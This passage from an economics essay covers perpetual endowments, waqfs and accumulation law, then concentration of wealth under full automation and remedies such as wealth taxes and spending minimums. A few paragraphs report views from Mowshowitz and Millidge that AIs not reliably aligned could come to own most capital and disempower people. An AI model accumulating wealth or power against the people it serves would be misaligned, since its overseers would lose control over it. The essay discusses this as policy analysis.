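The next table applies the formula to a single century. The middle row uses a figure from Branwen's essay *The Narrowing Circle*, which quotes historical research on waqfs, the perpetual endowments of Islamic law. Only a fifth of the waqfs that held cash instead of land lasted longer than a century, because their founders had fixed the interest rates at which the waqfs could lend.

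| Yearly risk of total loss | Chance of surviving 100 years | Expected multiple at a 2% return | Expected multiple at a 5% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Trammell's example) | 61% | 4.4 | 80 |
| 1.6% (cash waqfs) | 20% | 1.4 | 26 |
| 4.5% (Branwen's estimate) | 1% | 0.07 | 1.3 |

Branwen's conclusion therefore depends on both his high death rate and his low return. The death rate looks too high for a charitable endowment, since it is based on organisations in general, including businesses that fail through competition. The low return is harder to dismiss, given Franklin's and Burt's results.

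The two men also disagree about what past failures prove. Branwen points out that very few of the Islamic world's tens of thousands of waqfs survive, and that no endowed institution of the Greco-Roman world is known to have lasted to the present. Trammell answers that these closures were not independent. If one large waqf were divided into a billion tiny ones and a conquering army seized them all, a historian might conclude that a waqf's chance of survival is below one in a billion. But there would have been only one disaster, and it could have been an unlikely one.

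Branwen replied that real waqfs had separate managers, property and purposes, and that correlated failures make the estimated survival rate less certain but don't change it. Trammell is right that even a billion failures are weak evidence about the next fund if they share one cause. But Branwen's examples come from several civilisations over two thousand years, so a single conquest can't explain them all, and correlation doesn't make any one fund safer.

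Trammell also suggested that some of the failed institutions were never meant to be permanent. Branwen convincingly replied that people founded temples and monasteries to last for ever, and that Islamic law did not allow a temporary waqf.

### Does a bigger fund attract seizure?

Branwen argues that the risk of seizure rises with a fund's size. The Catholic Church owned about a quarter of England before Henry VIII took its monasteries, and Japanese warlords destroyed Buddhist monasteries that had become military powers. All About Estates' *The US Endowment Crisis and Tudor Oligarchs* compares the English seizures with recent American bills to tax university endowments, including one that would take 21 per cent of their net income. Trammell doubts that the risk rises with size, and Branwen reports that he cited pogroms, whose victims were often poor. Branwen didn't think the cases were comparable,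 because poor people have little to seize.

The history of waqfs partly supports both. Waqfs owned about three quarters of Turkey's arable land in 1923 and half of Algeria's farmland in the mid-nineteenth century, so perpetual endowments can come to hold much of a country's wealth. In the two and a half centuries before 1517, six rulers of Egypt tried to confiscate major waqfs and mostly failed. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took scores of waqfs in the 1470s to pay for his army and public works, but the reaction was so strong that his son returned the property. Newly independent Greece, however, seized waqf land covering about a third of the country.

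Many of these waqfs had people who depended on them and so had reason to defend them. In eighteenth-century Istanbul, waqf kitchens fed up to 30,000 people a day. A fund that pays out nothing for centuries has no such defenders, and its future beneficiaries may even want the money released early, as Holdeen's did.

If the risk does rise with the fund's size, it will eventually equal the return, and saving beyond that point will lower the fund's expected value. A patient donor would need to start spending before then.

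### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge, an organisation that helps entrepreneurs give part of their wealth to charity, took up Trammell's idea. Its first proposal (Founders Pledge, 2020) described a fund that would invest contributions by default, "potentially over centuries or millennia to come", and make grants only when there was a strong case that giving was better than investing. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which aims to protect humanity's long-term future, opened in 2021 with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Trammell joined its management committee.

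The founders hoped to reach $100 million within ten years and then make the fund an independent charity. Most of that would have to come from new gifts, since a 7 per cent return would only double the first million in a decade. Even $100 million would be tiny beside the "upwards of a trillion dollars" that American philanthropic institutions control, according to *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (Galle, 2021).

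Unlike Thellusson's trustees, the fund's managers can decide to spend at any time. This answers part of Chief Justice Gibson's objection in *Hillyard v. Miller*, since someone has the power to stop the accumulation. But Trammell's argument gives them no reason to use that power soon.

### Why society might limit what a donor should do

Trammell considers what a single patient donor should do, given how everyone else behaves. A small donor does no visible harm by waiting and may do more good. But if many donors wait for centuries, the funds' managers gain power over the living, who lose the use of a growing stock of wealth. A donor can therefore consistently support a legal limit on accumulation for everyone and keep saving while there is none.

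Taxpayers also have a claim, because they subsidize these funds and may never see the benefit. In the United States, donors deduct charitable gifts from their taxable income, and the funds then grow tax-free. Galle points out that these subsidies become more valuable the longer the money stays unspent, so the law rewards saving even in times of great need.

*The Invisible Hand from the Grave* (2019) raises the deeper objection that nobody thinks the dead should keep their votes, so it is hard to see why they should control their wealth for ever. Hanson answers that "dominating" donors are less threatening when they are dead and can act only through visible and mostly altruistic instructions. But this answer applies less to funds that give their managers more discretion, such as the Patient Philanthropy Fund.

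The main American limit is a payout requirement, which obliges private foundations to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets every year. A foundation that earns 7 per cent and pays out 5 per cent grows by about 1.7 per cent a year, or fivefold in a century, compared with 868-fold if it paid out nothing. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, the foundation's share of it slowly shrinks. Bouchard repeats a claim by the philosopher David Thorstad that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. The claim is too strong for the United States, where a foundation may still last for ever and grow, and for England, where charities may accumulate income for 21 years.

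Daniel's *US bill limiting patient philanthropy?* draws on a newspaper report to describe gaps in the American rule. A foundation can also meet the requirement by giving to a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants later. These accounts have no payout requirement, so the money can keep compounding. A foundation can also count salaries and travel expenses for the donor's family towards the 5 per cent it must pay out.

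In June 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill to close both gaps. Donors could have claimed the full tax deduction at once only if their donor-advised funds paid out the money within 15 years. If they waited until the payout to claim it, the funds could have taken up to 50 years. Campaigners, including the Patriotic Millionaires, had already asked Congress to double foundations' payout requirement to 10 per cent for three years. At that rate, even a foundation earning 7 per cent would have shrunk.

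## Wealth that compounds under full automation

The American payout requirement applies to foundations but not to private owners, who may save as much as they like. In December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on what would happen to private fortunes under full automation, when machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute, without human labour. They conclude that without heavy taxes, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs, and especially to those who saved the most.

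The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality already tends to grow this way, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think his argument doesn't fit the past but will probably hold in the future.

### Why scarce labour holds capital back

Machines today need people to run them. If ten carpenters already have all the hammers they can use, another hammer adds almost nothing to what they build, while another carpenter adds a lot. So when rich people save and invest heavily, they raise wages and lower the return on capital, including their own.

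The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when machines become relatively cheaper. In the standard model,

capital income / labour income = *c* × (*K* / *L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *c* is a constant. If σ is 0.5, doubling the capital per worker halves capital's income relative to labour's. If σ is 2, the same doubling raises it by about 41 per cent. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that machines do not easily replace workers, at least in the United States. That would explain why capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent despite centuries of saving.

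Under full automation, robots could build and staff the next factory, so adding capital would not lower its return, and capital's share of income would approach 100 per cent. Incomes would then depend on who owned the capital, and ownership is much more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for holdings of public shares. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

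Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two owners start equally rich, and one reinvests all their income while the other spends a fifth of theirs. After a century, the first is 2.6 times as rich as the second at a 5 per cent return, and about 113 times as rich at 30 per cent.

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital's share of income would ever get near 100 per cent. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that labour's share vanishes only if machines replace people perfectly in every task or if capital grows without limit. Unlimited growth requires the return on new capital to stay permanently above what investors need. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's equipment obsolete. If hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, a new machine must earn 33 per cent a year to be worth building.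 Once returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 per cent.

Albrecht may well be right about the endpoint, but patient owners could gain a growing share of capital without it. His model gives every saver the same patience. If some people will keep saving for a 2 per cent return while others need at least 4 per cent, the impatient group will start to spend its capital once returns drop below 4 per cent. The patient group will keep buying until it owns nearly everything. This logic implies that patient families should already own most of the world's capital. They don't, so something besides scarce labour must be breaking up large fortunes.

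### What has broken up fortunes so far

Trammell gave his explanation in June 2026, in a discussion that Patel hosted with Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Trammell said that some rich people have always wanted to accumulate without limit, but what economists call "dissipation shocks" stopped them. The owners died, and their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

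Patel added that heirs once had no easy way to own a share of the whole economy. A small fraction of the businesses of a century ago accounts for most of the value today, and families that did not own them fell behind. He suggested that the Rockefellers' heirs would be trillionaires by now if they had been able to invest in everything.

In their essay, Trammell and Patel worried that small investors would miss the best returns because so much AI wealth was in private companies. By June Trammell was less worried. He estimated that private companies made up well under 20 per cent of the total value of sizeable American companies, and he expected the AI developers to list their shares before long. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Herbst's *Fourteen to One* (2026).

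Trammell and Patel expect rich families to try harder to stop their heirs from spending. Under full automation, an heir who squandered a fortune could not rebuild it from wages, and neither could the next generation. English landowners once used the fee tail, which kept an estate in the family by barring its owner from disposing of it. Most Western countries abolished it one or two centuries ago, but a trust can still give descendants wealth without the right to spend it quickly. AI could strengthen such arrangements, because it may be much easier to commit an AI to a fixed policy than to commit a person to one.

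Michael Vincent, a legal scholar, had described such a trust more than a decade earlier. *Can Bossy Billionaires Now Boss Forever? (2012)*, an article by Inequality.org, summarises his paper on the "robo-trust". When a descendant asks for money, the software assesses the person's sincerity from their face, reviews their income, marriage and religion, and decides whether to pay. Defenders of perpetual trusts had argued that human trustees would soften a dead settlor's unreasonable terms. Vincent argued that a settlor could now do without them, and he wanted Congress to restore the rule against perpetuities.

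Charitable funds would also gain, especially those committed to spending slowly. Trammell and Patel think the American payout requirement would become "close to meaningless" at high returns. Five per cent of assets is about 70 per cent of a foundation's income when it earns 7 per cent, but only a sixth when it earns 30 per cent. At the higher return, a foundation could pay out only the minimum and still outgrow anyone who spent a larger share of their income.

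### Owners who value accumulation for itself

In the June discussion, Patel argued that selection would favour owners who never wanted to stop reinvesting. Firms or AIs that reinvest everything grow faster than the rest, so a few would eventually be enough to shape the whole economy. He thought some people already behaved this way. Mark Zuckerberg could turn his stake in Meta into dividends and spend them, but he prefers to let the company build more data centres. Patel's extreme case was a von Neumann probe, a self-copying spacecraft that uses each solar system it reaches to send out more probes.

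Imas disagreed, arguing that people usually get enough of what money can buy and then want admiration, which is why the great industrialists built libraries. If most people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, returns on capital would also fall, and the rich would have less reason to invest. Patel answered that the industrialists gave their money away because they were going to die.

Imas conceded that Patel's story would be right for anyone who wanted accumulation for its own sake. He also had no answer to the possibility that, with wealth so concentrated, a few such people would be enough. Trammell said that such people already exist, and that others without this taste might still accumulate to win political or religious influence. A utilitarian might do so to create vast numbers of happy beings.

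Imas describes most people accurately, but selection favors the exceptions, who prefer to keep accumulating. His reply depends on rich people dying and leaving their money to heirs with ordinary tastes. Peter Thellusson was one exception. He preferred a growing fund to the comfort of his living relatives, but even he needed trustees and judges to carry out his wishes after he died.

### Would people still own the capital?

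Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Trammell and Patel worry about the wrong owners. In *Dos Capital* he accepts that their conclusion follows from their premises but finds several of them implausible, including that people would go on holding the capital and that governments would respect property rights without limit. In his view, the best returns would go to AIs told to seek them. AIs would end up with nearly all property if the law let them own it, and would find it hard to trade at all if it didn't.

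Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from history in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Europe's landed aristocracy held most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but it lost its dominance within one or two centuries. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital, most of the growth went to newcomers, and landowners could not tell in advance which ventures to buy. Millidge expects human investors to have the same trouble in an economy that AIs run and understand better than they do. Thellusson's fund fits this account, since his trustees had to keep buying land until 1856.

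Some of Millidge's readers objected that many heirs of the nobility are still rich. Others argued that faithful AIs would use their superior knowledge to benefit their owners. The second reply seems right on that assumption, so the dispute depends on whether developers can build AIs that reliably do what people want. If they can, Trammell and Patel's problem of concentrated human ownership remains; otherwise, the main accumulators would be AIs, which a tax on human heirs would miss.

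In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson doubts that ownership would matter so much if robots could meet everyone's material needs, and he expects people to keep paying for other people's company and work. Mowshowitz would also be content to live in great comfort while others owned galaxies, but he takes seriously the fear that great wealth turns into political power. Lord Hawkesbury had the same fear in 1800, and abundance does nothing to remove it.

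### The rule of 1800 with high returns and undying owners

Trammell and Patel don't mention the Accumulations Act, but its terms can be applied to the world they describe. Because the Act covered only directions in deeds and wills, it would not have applied to Zuckerberg's stake in Meta or to an AI company that reinvested all its earnings. *Re Dodwell* later confined the English limit to human settlors, and on that reasoning a trust set up by an AI would presumably have been exempt too.

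The Act would have applied to a fortune left in trust at death, but one of the four accumulation periods it allowed was the settlor's own life, so a settlor who never died could have accumulated for ever. The traditional rule against perpetuities has a similar weakness, because it counts from the death of a life in being. Jeff Kaufman suggests in *Perpetuities via Frozen Embryos?* that a frozen embryo might count as a life in being, though nobody has tried the idea in court. A fixed period, like England's present 125 years, avoids both problems.

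Fixed periods have a different weakness, because a fund can grow much more in the same time if returns rise.

| Yearly return | Growth over 21 years | Time to grow 2.8-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8-fold | 21 years |
| 10% | 7.4-fold | 11 years |
| 30% | 247-fold | 4 years |
| 100% | 2.1 million-fold | 18 months |

These multiples overstate the danger, since other people's capital would be growing quickly too. A better measure is how much larger a trust would become than an equal fortune whose owner spent a fifth of the income. With returns of 5 per cent, a trust that accumulated everything would be about 22 per cent larger after 21 years. At 30 per cent, it would be 2.7 times as large. A legislature could shorten the permitted accumulation period, but it would have to keep adjusting it as returns changed.

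Under a shorter accumulation period, the recipients of the income could still save it. The Act only moved the decision about saving from the dead to their heirs, which was enough to break up fortunes as long as the heirs spent freely. If heirs followed an AI adviser's plan to save nearly everything, the money would keep compounding outside the trust.

### Taxing wealth or making owners spend it

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital. They admit it would slow growth, because under full automation growth would come from saving. They would tax large inheritances most heavily and subsidise small ones. People care less about what they leave to heirs than about what they spend themselves, and roughly half of what they leave is money they didn't live long enough to use. An inheritance tax should therefore reduce saving by less than a tax on the living would. Mowshowitz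 objects that if the very rich stop dying, there will be no inheritances to tax.

Trammell and Patel also suggest extending the payout requirement from foundations to individuals, which comes closer to the purpose of the 1800 Act. Each owner would have to spend a minimum share of their wealth every year, and the state would take any shortfall. They call this "a somewhat ham-fisted 100% tax on saving above some bar", but they like that it is simple and that politicians need not call it a tax.

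They don't compare the two remedies in detail, but some arithmetic helps. If wealth earns a return *r* and its owner must give up a share *m* each year, by paying tax or by spending, it grows each year by a factor of

(1 + *r*) × (1 − *m*)

A fortune that earns an annual return *r* will not outgrow an economy growing at a rate *g* if the share paid out each year, *m*, is at least 1 − (1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*). With a 7 per cent return and 2 per cent growth, the minimum is 4.7 per cent, close to the present American rate for foundations. With a 30 per cent return and 10 per cent growth, it is about 15 per cent. A fixed percentage would therefore go out of date, and a legislature would do better to tie the required payout to the gap between returns and growth.

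If an owner would otherwise spend nothing, a tax and a spending minimum set at the same rate slow the fortune's growth equally. The minimum targets accumulation more precisely, since it costs nothing to an owner who already spends enough, but it raises no money for people who own nothing. In Thellusson's day, a rich family's spending paid servants, builders and shopkeepers. Under full automation, it would mostly pay the owners of other machines, unless the law counted gifts to the poor as spending.

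A spending minimum also needs a definition of spending. Trammell and Patel note that owners might "spend" on research that is really investment, and Mowshowitz predicts enormous waste as owners consume things merely to comply. A wealth tax avoids this problem, but both policies require valuing the owner's assets every year, which is difficult for stakes in private companies.

Albrecht objects that savers can escape the tax by saving less, even if every country imposes it. Lower saving means less capital and lower wages, which would be a serious problem during the transition, when most people would still depend on wages. The objection is weaker as an argument against limiting accumulation, because an owner who escapes the tax by spending has stopped accumulating. A spending minimum would also lower wages, since it too works by reducing saving.

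Capital can also move abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. The second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, or within a year at 100 per cent. Robot factories would not need a skilled workforce nearby, and owners might put some of them at sea or in space. A tax haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it, so Trammell and Patel think a capital tax would need strong international agreement. Mowshowitz thinks the major powers could enforce such a tax worldwide if they wanted to, but doubts that voters would still control those powers.

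A spending minimum would apply to the owner wherever the factory was, so moving the factory would not avoid it. The same is true of a tax on residents' total wealth. Either would fail if the owner moved, and a company or an AI could probably change its legal home more easily than a person with a family could.

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, modelled some of these responses. Wealth taxes cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, even though the simulated owners hid some assets and moved others offshore. But in a country that imported its AI, as Britain might, the profits left as licence fees, and foreigners gradually came to own about 70 per cent of the capital, which a tax on residents' wealth could not reach. A spending minimum for residents would presumably miss the fees too, but a levy on AI revenue in the country where the company earned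 it could reach them.

Another option is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital itself. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI (2026)* compares it with a capital tax that pays for a basic income. The two can produce the same distribution of after-tax income, but the tax gives the original owners a reason to hide their capital, move it abroad or lobby against raising the payments as the economy grows.

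In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 per cent on billionaires' wealth. This was a mild version of a capital tax, but opponents said it would drive the wealthy out of the state (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). Billionaires spent $378 million against it, and its opponents outspent its supporters by more than ten to one (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Voters also passed a measure that makes such a tax much harder to enact in future (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*).
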